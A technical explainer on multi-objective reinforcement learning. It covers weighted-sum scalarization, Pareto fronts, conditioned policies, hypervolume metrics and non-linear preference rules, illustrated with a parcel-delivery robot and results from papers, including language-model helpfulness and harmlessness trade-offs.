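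Twelve years later, Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with a standard software library. They used the same 11 weightings, trained for 400,000 steps with each and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and instead keeps the non-dominated value vectors for each state and action.

| Method | Optimal policies found, out of 10 | Hypervolume (maximum 801.84) |
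|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarization | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

Chebyshev scalarization did much worse than in 2013, so its earlier success evidently depended on details of the set-up. The results for linear weights are consistent with the geometry in both experiments.

The hypervolume column makes the methods look closer than they are. Linear weights reached 97 per cent of the maximum hypervolume but found only a fifth of the policies. Hypervolume depends on the reference point, which here was a time penalty of 50, although no penalty can exceed 10 with this discounting. With that reference point, the path to the farthest treasure alone earns about 96 per cent of the maximum.

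Agents trained on scalarized rewards often found other treasures early in training but later stopped going to them. Shah and Jeewa suspect that scalarization favors certain regions of the solution space. For linear weights, a simpler explanation is that the other eight treasures aren't optimal under any weighting, so an agent that stops going to them is getting better at maximizing its scalarized reward.

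Their other test was Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of colored shapes on its way to a goal. Each kind is a separate objective, and nobody knows the true Pareto front. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 64 weightings for 800,000 steps each. In their results table, linear weights found 12 policies and Chebyshev scalarization found 9, although the text gives 14 and 11. Linear weights also had the larger hypervolume, 71.38 against 49. Four-Room had too many states and actions for Pareto Q-learning.

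At least 50 of the 64 linear weightings in Four-Room therefore added no new policy. Shah and Jeewa rightly count this as wasted computation, but it doesn't show that the problem has unsupported policies. A supported policy is usually optimal for a range of weights, so duplicates would appear even if linear weightings could reach the entire front.

### Choosing at random

Suppose that instead of taking the same route every day, the robot flips a coin each morning between B and D. Over many days it averages 20 parcels and 3.5 kWh, which is as many parcels as C for 1.5 kWh less. If it instead takes B on 80 per cent of days and D on the rest, it averages 26 parcels and 5 kWh, which is 6 parcels more than C for the same energy. C is therefore dominated on average if the robot may choose at random. By changing the probabilities, the robot can reach every point on the edge between D and B, and likewise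 between B and A. In Deep Sea Treasure, random choices between the nearest and farthest treasures dominate the other eight in the same way.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in any process with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and no fixed end, the value vectors of all stochastic policies form a convex set. This is less obvious than the coin flip suggests, because a robot that flips a coin once and then sticks to the chosen route has to remember the result. The proof covers policies without a memory, which draw an action at random in each state using the same probabilities every time. If two routes crossed, a robot following such a policy might start on one and finish on the other.

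They mention that the theorem also follows from older work on constrained decision processes, which gives a short proof. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value on objective i is then the sum of x(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions. The numbers x(s, a) can't be negative, and in every state s′ the visits have to add up:

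Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. These conditions are linear, so if two tables of x satisfy them, so does their average. Any table that satisfies them also belongs to some policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ′ x(s, a′). The average of two policies' tables therefore belongs to a third policy without a memory, and its value vector is exactly the average of the first two.

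An example by Lu and colleagues has two states, two actions, two objectives and a discount factor of 0.5. After any action, the agent stays where it is or moves to the other state with equal probability. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of (1, 5) and action *b* gives (5, 1). In state 2, *a* gives (10, 1) and *b* gives (5, 2). If the agent starts in state 1, the expected discounted number of visits is 1.5 for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2, so always taking *a* has the value 1.5 × (1, 5) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (6.5, 8). The table lists all four deterministic policies.

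| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value vector | Best when the weight on objective 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| *a* | *a* | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| *b* | *a* | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| *b* | *b* | (10, 2.5) | never |

The last policy is Pareto-optimal among the four, but no weighting selects it. A stochastic policy that takes *a* with probability 5/12 in state 1 and always takes *a* in state 2 has value (10, 4.5), which dominates the last policy's value.

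Because the set of value vectors is convex, a sliding line can touch every point of its Pareto front. Lu and colleagues conclude that every Pareto-optimal value vector is optimal for some choice of weights. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a sharper result for fixed-length episodes, that a stochastic policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some choice of all-positive weights. If a weight is zero, a dominated policy can tie for best. For example, an owner who gives energy no weight would accept a route with 40 parcels and 30 kWh as readily as route A. For deterministic policies, Qiu and colleagues confirm that weights may miss some of the front.

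Lu and colleagues write that for more than a decade researchers believed that the value vectors of stochastic policies form irregular shapes, citing 2008 work by Vamplew and colleagues as an example. This belief explains why textbook criticism of weighted sums is often worded too broadly. The criticism is correct for deterministic policies, which people often want because they are easier to predict and test.

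### Averages and single days

Whether the coin flip is a good substitute for C depends on what the owner needs each day. Suppose the robot's battery holds 5 kWh. The coin flip uses 3.5 kWh on average, but on days when it selects B, the robot needs 6 kWh and stops before the end of its route. Spare energy on later days doesn't make up for the unfinished route.

A utility function turns a list of returns into a single measure of how good they are for the owner. Researchers distinguish two ways of applying it. *Scalarized expected returns* apply the function to the average returns, u(E[**R**]), where **R** is the list of total rewards from one run. *Expected scalarized returns* apply it to each run and then average the results, E[u(**R**)]. The second measures preferences over what happens in individual runs, and Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) study it in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning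 With Nonlinear Preferences*.

For the robot with the small battery, suppose a day's utility is the number of parcels if the route uses at most 5 kWh, and zero otherwise.

| Policy | Average parcels | Average energy | Utility of the averages | Average utility per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 30 | 6 kWh | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 20 | 5 kWh | 20 | 20 |
| Always D | 10 | 1 kWh | 10 | 10 |
| B or D, 50:50 | 20 | 3.5 kWh | 20 | 5 |
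| B or D, 80:20 | 26 | 5 kWh | 26 | 2 |

The 80:20 mixture is best when judged by averages, but when judged day by day it is worse than any route the battery can manage, and C is best. With a linear utility function, the last two columns would always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The convexity theorem applies to averages, so it can't help an owner who has to get through each day on one charge.

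If the owner instead pays a monthly electricity bill and promises a customer a monthly total of parcels, good days offset bad ones over the month, and the mixture is better than C. The robot could alternate between B and D instead of tossing a coin. That makes the schedule predictable, but the policy must then depend on the date. A dam operator who manages both electricity and floods may need both criteria, because average output is a fair measure of electricity, but a lake that is low on average can still flood a town.

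The same issue arises for deterministic policies when the environment is random. If traffic made C use 3 kWh on half of all days and 7 kWh on the others, its average would still be 5 kWh and the utility of its averages would still be 20. But the robot would run out of energy on half of all days, and its average utility would be 10. The value vector would not show this change. Ropke's (2026) dissertation accordingly describes the Pareto front as capturing efficient trade-offs "for certain decision-makers".

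Sometimes the engineer can remove the policies that break a limit before weighting the rest. With the 5 kWh battery, only C and D remain, and C is best for every λ below 2.5. C was unsupported because of B, which this robot can't complete. The engineer can check four routes individually, but a learning agent has too many policies to check each one, so the limit has to be part of what it learns.

### Ties along the edges

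Even for an owner who cares only about averages, a policy that weights can reach may be hard to select. Suppose the owner wants the 80:20 mixture of B and D. No value of λ selects that mixture alone. At λ = 4, B, D and all their mixtures tie, so an algorithm that maximizes the score may return any of them. At any other λ, it never mixes the two.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The rewards of any random mixture add up to 1, so equal weights leave all mixtures tied, and a weight of 0.51 on the first objective selects only the second action. They call linear weights less controllable for this reason, and show that Chebyshev scalarization can single out each mixture with its own weights.

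Lu and colleagues give two practical reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums find so few of the available policies. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms favor deterministic policies, because with a single reward some deterministic policy is always optimal. With several objectives, nearly all the Pareto-optimal value vectors need a stochastic policy. Second, almost every weighting selects a corner. In their two-state example, a mixture ties with the corners only when the weight on the first objective is 1/6 or 1/2, and an engineer who knew these numbers would still miss them through rounding. Small estimation errors in learned values also break the tie.

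Their remedy adds a term to each reward that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over actions. The new reward vector is **R** + αf(π)**1**, where f is a strongly concave function such as the entropy, α sets its strength, and **1** is a vector of ones, so every objective gets the same bonus. Strong concavity means that f of the average of two different sets of probabilities exceeds the average of their f values by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between them. A mixture of policies therefore gets a larger bonus than the average of their separate bonuses, and the flat edges of the Pareto front bend outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that every weighting then selects exactly one value vector, that some weighting selects each vector on the new front, and that small changes in the weights change the result only slightly.

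When the function is entropy, this is the bonus that many algorithms already use for exploration. With a weight of 1 on parcels and λ on energy, the robot's weighted sum multiplies the bonus by 1 + λ. If α = 0.2 and λ = 4, the robot earns one point per unit of entropy and takes B and D 49.9 per cent of the time each. Setting λ to 3.74 makes it take B about 79 per cent of the time and D about 20, for an average of about 26 parcels and 5 kWh. The owner can now reach a chosen mixture by adjusting λ, but λ is no longer just the exchange rate between parcels and energy. At an exchange rate of 3.74, the plain weighted sum would always select B.

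The bonus also rewards the robot for taking bad routes. At λ = 4 and α = 2, the robot takes routes A and C 18 per cent of the time each. It averages 23.5 parcels for 4.9 kWh, about 2 parcels fewer than the best mixture of B and D for that energy. A very small α keeps the robot close to the original front but leaves the mixture as hard to get as before. With α = 0.002, the owner would need to set λ to about 3.997 to get the 80:20 mixture.

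Lu and colleagues saw this trade-off in tests on a simulated one-legged robot, using four values of α between 0.02 and 0.8. Larger values made training faster and more consistent, but final performance dropped at α = 0.8. They drew the weights at random from a region around equal weights, so the test measures how well the agent maximizes weighted sums, not how accurately a user can select a particular mixture.

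### Tracing the whole front

If the process is fully known, an engineer can find the complete front without searching through weights. Lu et al. and Qiu et al. both show that the set of value vectors is convex, and Qiu et al. also show that it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, use this structure to compute the front exactly. They prove that every corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy and that, for almost all possible rewards and transition probabilities, the policies at two neighbouring corners differ in only one state.

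In the two-state example, moving along the front from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) changes only the action in state 2, and moving from there to (12.5, 2) changes only the action in state 1.

The algorithm of Li and colleagues first solves the problem with arbitrary positive weights, which gives one corner of the front. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from this one in a single state, and discards the dominated ones. It computes the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current one, and keeps the edges and faces around the current corner that some positive weights would select. It adds the other corners of these edges and faces to a queue and repeats the process for each until the queue is empty, examining each corner of the front once. In a problem with five states and five actions, it checks 20 of the 3,125 deterministic policies at each corner.

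Starting from route B, the algorithm would compare A, C and D, find the edges from B to A and from B to D, and add A and D to the queue. At A and D it would find edges to C, but it would reject those edges because no positive weights select them.

With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front, but with three, finding the flat faces between corners takes considerably more work, so Li and colleagues compute the faces as well. They point out that sampling weights on a grid can easily miss the low-dimensional parts of the front. The starting weights don't affect the result, and neither do the units, because measuring energy in megajoules stretches the front without changing which policies are at its corners.

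The method needs to know every transition probability and reward, and it assumes the agent could start in any state. Large problems can also have very many corners. When the process isn't known, learning methods have to approximate the front. Ropke develops one approach, which splits the task into single-objective problems that standard algorithms can solve.

An exact front in this sense still leaves out route C, because Li and colleagues count a policy as Pareto-optimal only if no stochastic policy dominates it. An owner with a 5 kWh battery would have to search the deterministic policies that their algorithm discards.

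## What does training one policy for all weights achieve?

The methods so far either train one robot for each exchange rate or compute a complete front, which requires knowing every transition probability. An owner who hasn't settled on a rate, or whose rate changes with the price of electricity, would have to keep retraining the robot. Engineers can avoid this by training a weight-conditioned policy, a single neural network that takes the weights as an input along with the state. The owner can then choose λ after training and change it from day to day. But the weights still depend on the objectives' units, and training on weighted sums still doesn't favor route C.

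### Rescoring past experience

During training, the engineer draws objective weights at random, often at the start of each episode, gives them to the network as input and rewards it with the matching weighted sum. The network can also handle weights that weren't used in training, because similar inputs usually produce similar outputs.

The same drive can provide training data for many weightings, because the streets and the battery don't depend on the weights. Training would be slow if each drive were useful for only one weighting. Suppose the robot delivers 2 parcels on one stretch of road and uses 0.5 kWh. The reward for that step is 1.5 points at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 3 and −0.5 at λ = 5. If the engineer stores the reward vector (2, −0.5), the training program can calculate the reward for any λ later. Reusing drives this way requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that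 a different policy chose.

*Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Friedman and Fontaine, 2018) used a simple version of this idea. For every step the agent took, the training program stored k extra copies, each with newly drawn weights and the reward recomputed for those weights. The test task was to move a particle along a line from position −90 to 0. The particle loses a point for every time step before it arrives, and more points for fuel in proportion to its acceleration. After training, a single network moved the particle to 0 sooner and used more fuel as the weight on time rose.

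The network came close to the best policy for each weighting but didn't match it. When fuel mattered a lot, the best plan was to accelerate fully, coast and then brake fully. The network accelerated more gently. When time had no weight at all, the best plan was to stay still, but the network kept applying a small constant acceleration, which used fuel without getting the particle to the goal. The average cost varied a good deal with k and was lowest at k = 2.

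Rescoring a stored step with new weights changes its reward but not where it took place. If the robot has driven only route A for weeks, its stored data may contain nothing about route D.

### Sharing estimates between weightings

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose weights change during learning. Their network takes the state and the weights, and estimates each action's future reward on each objective as a vector of Q-values. They trained it on every stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights sampled from those used earlier, so that it wouldn't forget earlier policies. They also kept a separate store of complete episodes with very different returns. For the robot, this store would keep some drives along D during a long period of driving along A.

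Abels and colleagues tested their methods on Minecart, a problem in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and burns fuel. The weights are prices, so the exchange rates have a clear meaning. Seven regions of the weight space have different optimal policies, including one where fuel is so expensive that the cart should collect nothing. Of the methods compared, only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes in the weights and reached optimal policies when the weights changed regularly. Keeping a store of diverse episodes improved every algorithm tested.

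Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Abels and colleagues calculate the target for weights **w** from the network's estimates for those same weights:

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**), where a\* maximizes **w** · **Q**(s′, a, **w**).

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, also search the estimates for other weights:

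The learning target is **y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, **w**\*), where a\* and **w**\* are the action and weights that jointly maximize **w** · **Q**(s′, a, **w′**) over all actions a and weights **w′**.

The envelope update still scores every candidate estimate with the current weights **w**, but the estimates may come from any weighting.

Suppose the four routes share their first street and separate at a junction, and the robot is training at λ = 3.5. The network's estimates for A and D are correct at this λ, and they score 5 and 6.5. Because it has had little training at this λ, it wrongly estimates that B delivers 20 parcels for 6 kWh, which scores −1. The ordinary update therefore uses D's value. But the network has learned at λ = 3 that B delivers 30 parcels for 6 kWh. The envelope update finds this estimate, which scores 9 at λ = 3.5, and uses it as the target.

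Yang and colleagues prove that each exact envelope update shrinks the largest error in the weighted score to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to the best achievable score for every weighting. The theorem covers only the score, so at λ = 4, where B and D tie, the estimate can settle on either route. In their experiments, the envelope update did better than the ordinary one, and on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* its average weighted score over random weights was about twice as high.

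Searching more estimates can also spread errors. If the network overestimates A's deliveries at one weighting, the envelope update can copy that error to every weighting that values parcels highly. Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard way to reduce such overestimates.

Their training also starts with a loss that sums the squared errors on each objective. An error of 5 parcels contributes 25 to this loss. If the engineer measures energy in kilowatt-hours, an error of 0.1 kWh contributes 0.01. In watt-hours, the same error contributes 10,000, so the network would mostly learn to predict energy. During training, Yang and colleagues gradually replace this loss with the error in the weighted score, which doesn't depend on the unit if the engineer converts the weights as well.

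Generalized policy improvement shares information between weightings when the agent acts. Suppose the agent has several policies and a vector **Q**ᵢ of estimates for each. For new weights **w**, it takes the action

a = argmaxₐ maxᵢ **w** · **Q**ᵢ(s, a).

In each state, the agent picks the action that would lead to the highest score if it then followed one of the old policies. If its estimates of these scores are exact, the resulting policy scores at least as high under **w** as every old policy. It can score higher because the agent repeats the comparison in every state and can switch between old policies.

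GPI-LS, a method from 2023, uses this principle to choose which weights to train on. It needs few interactions with the environment but a lot of computation. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026) report in *Momba* that 300,000 steps took more than 120 hours in their experiments.

### Which weights the training draws

Drawing the weights at random has the same problem as setting both to 1, because the result depends on the units. Suppose the weight on parcels is w, the weight on energy is 1 − w, and the engineer draws w evenly between 0 and 1. With energy in kilowatt-hours, λ = (1 − w)/w, so the thresholds at λ = 2.5 and λ = 4 fall at w = 0.286 and w = 0.2. The network's training is therefore 71 per cent on weightings where A is best, 9 per cent where B is best and 20 per cent where D is best. The table shows how these shares change with the unit.

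| Measure of energy | A is best | B is best | D is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hours | 71.4% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Megajoules | 41.0% | 11.6% | 47.4% |
| Watt-hours | 0.25% | 0.15% | 99.6% |
| Parcels and energy each divided by their range | 42.9% | 11.7% | 45.5% |

If energy is measured in watt-hours, B would be best for one or two of 1,000 random weightings. Dividing each objective by its range makes each route's share of the weightings independent of the unit, but the shares then depend on which routes set the ranges, as with any normalization.

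Training on random weights usually maximizes the average weighted score, so a policy gains little from learning routes that are rarely best. With energy in kilowatt-hours, a robot that always takes the best route for its weights averages 16.07 points. A robot that never takes B but otherwise chooses correctly averages 16.04, a loss of 0.2 per cent. A robot that ignores the weights and always takes A averages 15 points, or 93 per cent of the maximum.

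An engineer can draw the exchange rate λ directly, but choosing its range takes some knowledge of how the owner values energy. If λ runs from 1 to 10 parcels per kilowatt-hour and the engineer draws it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 2 is as likely as 2 to 4, then A and D each get 40 per cent of the training and B gets 20. Measuring energy in watt-hours changes the range to 0.001 to 0.01 but leaves the shares the same.

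Even with good sampling, the network has to learn abrupt changes. Raising λ from 3.9 to 4.1 hardly changes the input, but it should move the robot from B to D. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems about allocating a city's resources, found that such jumps made the results worse and more variable. One of their agents often allocated some resources to an objective that gives no reward until production passes a threshold, but not enough to pass it, so the agent gave up other rewards for no gain.

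### Asking for a return instead of setting weights

A return-conditioned policy takes desired totals as input instead of weights. The owner could ask for 20 parcels and 5 kWh, which are route C's exact totals. This request contains no exchange rate, so the owner can ask for C even though no exchange rate selects it.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) developed this approach for several objectives, and *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applied it to epidemic control. The network receives the state, the desired return and the desired number of remaining steps. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and 1 from the number of steps. If the robot delivers 3 parcels for 0.5 kWh on its first street, the remaining request is 17 parcels and 4.5 kWh.

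The network learns by imitating its own past episodes. If an earlier drive delivered 20 parcels using 5 kWh, its actions are correct examples of how to get that return. These recorded actions are fixed targets, whereas the targets in Q-learning change as the estimates change.

To find better policies, the training program picks one of the non-dominated returns found so far and raises the request on one objective. It draws the increase uniformly between zero and the standard deviation of that objective across the non-dominated returns. For the four routes, the standard deviation of parcels is about 11, so starting from C, the program might request anything from 20 to 31 parcels for 5 kWh. The method relies on the network still acting sensibly when a request is slightly better than anything in its data. After training, the method always picks the action the network is most confident in, because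 it aims to cover all Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, including unsupported ones.

A desired return is also easier to understand than a weight, because it is in the units that the owner uses. But the owner has to know what is possible. No drive matches a request for 40 parcels and 1 kWh, and the method has no rule for choosing a sensible compromise. The network can also learn from results that were due to chance. If traffic made route C use 3 kWh on half of all days and 7 kWh on the others, the record would contain drives that delivered 20 parcels for 3 kWh. The network would learn to take C when asked for 20 parcels and 3 kWh, although it would succeed only half the time.

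### Language models that take the weights as an input

Developers of language models face the same problem when users want different trade-offs between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that training 11 separate models, one for each weighting of two objectives, took about 102 GPU hours with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

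Rewarded soups, also from 2023, needs only one model per objective. Developers start from the same model each time, train each copy on a single reward and then average the copies' parameters:

θ(**w**) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

Averaging the models' parameters takes little compute, but nobody trains the averaged model on any weighted reward. The method assumes that parameters halfway between two models produce a good compromise between their behaviors. A weight of 0.5 therefore sets a point between the two models' parameters, not an exchange rate between rewards. Doubling the helpfulness reward doesn't change the averaging formula, but it can change the helpfulness model if training includes a KL penalty. A later version, Bone Soups, trains each model on an unequal mix of rewards instead of a single one. Another method mixes the models' next-token predictions, so every model has to run for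 each token.

Other methods extend direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, without a reinforcement learning step. According to Lee and colleagues, MODPO adapts this to several objectives but still produces a separate model for each weighting. MO-ODPO trains a single model with the weights written into the prompt. It has the model write two answers, marks the one with the higher weighted reward as better, and trains on the pair. Training uses only the order of the two answers, not the difference between their scores, but the units still matter because the reward that varies most usually determines the order. MO-ODPO therefore rescales each reward to a range of roughly 0 to 1 before weighting it.

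Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, also puts the weights in the prompt, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It trains the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum and changes the distribution of weights during training. Earlier methods use a fixed distribution, and the best one depends on the objectives. In Lee and colleagues' tests, weights concentrated around equal shares worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, that distribution made the model produce nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights, and one that favored extreme weights worked better.

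MAESTRO shifts the distribution towards weights where the current model scores worst. Raw scores could misdirect this shift because the best possible score depends on the weights. With all the weight on energy, the robot's best route scores −1, while with all the weight on parcels its best route scores 40. Choosing weights by low raw scores would therefore concentrate training on energy even after the robot had learned the best route for that weight, D. Lee and colleagues instead choose weights by comparing each answer's rewards with those of other answers in the same batch, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each objective. The model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so what "50% harmless, 50% helpful" means depends on the scales of the two reward models.

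The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of questions about potentially harmful subjects. Rewards-in-Context, a return-conditioned method, writes desired reward values into the prompt. Panacea builds the weights into the network's layers and trains on a fixed distribution. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the weighting where it did worst.

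| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's advantage was larger for humor and helpfulness, but nearly disappeared in a test on summaries. Its hypervolume there was 1.48, against 1.47 for Bone Soups, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Bone Soups also had the better lowest score. The two reward models in that test were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to learn. When Lee and colleagues scored the existing harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before.

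### What hypervolume measures

A weight-conditioned policy produces one trade-off for each weighting tested, and researchers usually compare the resulting sets by hypervolume. Each result covers the rectangle (or box, with three objectives) between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area or volume covered, counting overlaps once. Adding a new Pareto-optimal result increases the hypervolume, even if the result is unsupported, like C.

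Measuring energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours multiplies every hypervolume by 1,000, provided the reference point is converted too. The order of the methods on one task stays the same, but hypervolumes from different tasks aren't comparable. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports hypervolumes in the tens of thousands for a simulated swimming robot and in the tens of billions for a hopping robot with three objectives.

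The reference point can change how the methods rank. For each objective, Lee and colleagues take the worst value among the results of all the methods they compare, then make it worse by a tenth of the range. If the methods together find the four routes, the reference point is 7 parcels and 10.9 kWh. Adding a method that returns the useless route E (5 parcels for 30 kWh) moves it to 1.5 parcels and 32.9 kWh.

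| Routes that a method finds | Hypervolume without E | Hypervolume with E |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 29.7 | 881.7 |
| Only B | 112.7 | 766.7 |
| A, B and D | 136.7 | 1,038.2 |
| A, B, C and D | 146.7 | 1,048.2 |

Without E, a method that finds only B has almost four times the hypervolume of one that finds only A. With E, the method that finds only A has the larger hypervolume, even though neither method has changed. Finding C adds 10 to the hypervolume in both columns, an improvement of 7 per cent without E and 1 per cent with it.

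### Robot control and benchmarks in 2026

Momba combines the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, which adds an entropy bonus to every objective, with a more modern neural network. The network normalizes its inputs and parameters, and predicts the whole distribution of the weighted return instead of only its average. Štafa and colleagues tested Momba on seven simulated robot tasks, drawing the weights evenly for each episode, as in the robot example above. Its hypervolume was about 132 per cent higher than the original algorithm's and about 35 per cent higher than that of the runner-up, PGMORL, which trains a separate policy for each trade-off.

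Its expected utility was 16 per cent higher than PGMORL's. Expected utility is the average, over many sampled weightings, of the best weighted score in the method's set of results, so the way weights are sampled affects it just as it affects training. Štafa and colleagues test 100 evenly spaced weightings. For the delivery robot with energy in kilowatt-hours, A would score best under 71 of these, B under 9 and D under 20. In watt-hours, D would score best under 99 and A under one, so the test wouldn't show whether the robot had learned B.

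Training one network for all weights can take much less training. On a four-legged robot, Momba matched in 100,000 steps the results PGMORL reached after 48 million. PGMORL did better on the swimming robot, which Štafa and colleagues attribute to one objective being much harder than the other. They also found gaps in the range of trade-offs Momba found for two robots, which they attribute to linear scalarization. A stronger entropy bonus might fill the gaps, but it would also make the robots' behavior more random.

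The 2026 flow policy, FP2, learns from 1.8 million recorded runs without further interaction. It takes weights and a desired return as inputs. After training, the desired return is always set to the highest normalized value, so the weights alone select the trade-off. Over 36 comparisons, the median improvement was 0.98 per cent in hypervolume and 29.44 per cent in sparsity. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring results, and lower is better. It adds the squared gaps on all objectives, so it mixes units. For routes A, B and D, the squared gaps add up to 500 for parcels and 41 for energy in kilowatt-hours, but to 41 million for energy in watt-hours. Štafa and colleagues don't use sparsity because a method can get an excellent value by producing results that are all close together.

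Hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity do not depend on which weights produced which result. A robot that took D when the owner asked for parcels and A when the owner asked for low energy use would score the same on all three as one that did the opposite. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an ordering score, which measures how consistently an objective improves as its weight rises. It is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the results, not their units.

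On their largest problems, with 100 kinds of demand, the ordering score and the hypervolume favored different networks. A network designed for graph-shaped data had about four times the hypervolume of a plain network on each of the three problems, but its ordering scores were between 0.54 and 0.70, against 0.82 to 0.87 for the plain network. It found better trade-offs overall but followed the weights less closely, which matters to a user who will set the weights once and accept whatever the policy does.

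Units still affect the ordering score through the choice of test weights. A delivery robot that always takes the best route would get a rank correlation of about 0.80 over the 100 evenly spaced weightings when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, because it takes the same route for many of them. In watt-hours, the correlation would be 0.17.

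## Which trade-offs cannot be written as weights, and how are they learned?

An owner can't get route C by choosing λ, but can ask for it in other ways, such as forbidding any route that uses more than 5 kWh. Such rules rank value vectors without a weighted sum, so the owner chooses a limit, a target or a baseline instead of an exchange rate. Policies are harder to learn under these rules because most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on rewards that add up over time.

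### Orders, limits and distances

A lexicographic order ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Putting parcels first selects route A, and putting energy first selects route D. The owner doesn't have to choose any numbers, but with parcels first, the robot would use any amount of energy to deliver one more parcel.

The owner can instead set a target for each objective and prefer the policy that meets the most targets. If the targets are at least 20 parcels and at most 5 kWh, C meets both and the other routes each meet one. This rule gives no credit for exceeding a target, so A's 40 parcels count no more than C's 20.

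A constrained problem maximizes one objective subject to a limit on another. With a cap of 5 kWh per shift, only routes C and D are allowed, and C is better because it delivers more. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that also ranks the policies that break the limit by how close they come to meeting it. The order of the routes is then C, D, B, A. Ranking the routes that exceed the cap helps early in training, when the robot may not have found any route that meets it.

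Max-min ranks each policy by its worst objective. In the robot's value vectors, energy is negative and parcels are positive, so energy is always the worst objective and max-min selects D. The rule makes more sense if both objectives are measured as gains over a baseline. Suppose the robot replaces an older model that delivers 8 parcels for 6.5 kWh. Route A gains 32 parcels but uses 3.5 kWh more than the old robot, B gains 22 parcels and saves 0.5 kWh, C gains 12 and saves 1.5, and D gains 2 and saves 5.5. The smaller gain is −3.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 2 for D, so max-min again selects D.

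The product rule picks the policy with the largest product of gains, among those that are no worse than the baseline on any objective. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where the baseline is what each side gets if they don't reach an agreement. The products are 11 for B, 18 for C and 11 for D, so the rule picks C.

Chebyshev distance measures how far a policy is from an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective. For the robot this is 40 parcels for 1 kWh, which no route achieves. The rule multiplies the shortfall on each objective by a weight, and the distance is the largest of the results. With weights of 1 on parcels and 5 on energy,

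distance = max(40 − parcels, 5 × (energy − 1)).

The distances are 45 for A, 25 for B, 20 for C and 30 for D, so C is selected because it has the smallest distance. If the weight on parcels stays at 1, A is selected when the weight on energy is below about 1.1, B between 1.1 and 4, C between 4 and 7.5, and D above 7.5. Every route therefore has a range of weights that selects it, which is not the case with a weighted sum.

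Chebyshev distance counts only the largest shortfall, so it can stay the same when a policy improves. A route with 20 parcels for 4.5 kWh would be better than C, but its distance would also be 20. C would then be only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy beats it on every objective. A common remedy, the augmented Chebyshev function, breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the weighted sum.

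### Which rules survive a change of units

The table shows what happens if the engineer switches from kilowatt-hours to megajoules. Limits, baselines and the ideal point are amounts of energy, so the engineer converts them too, but does not change the weights.

| Rule | Route with kWh | Route with megajoules |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 1 and 3 | B | D |
| Lexicographic, parcels first | A | A |
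| Lexicographic, energy first | D | D |
| Targets of 20 parcels and 5 kWh | C | C |
| Cap of 5 kWh per shift | C | C |
| Max-min of gains over the old robot | D | C |
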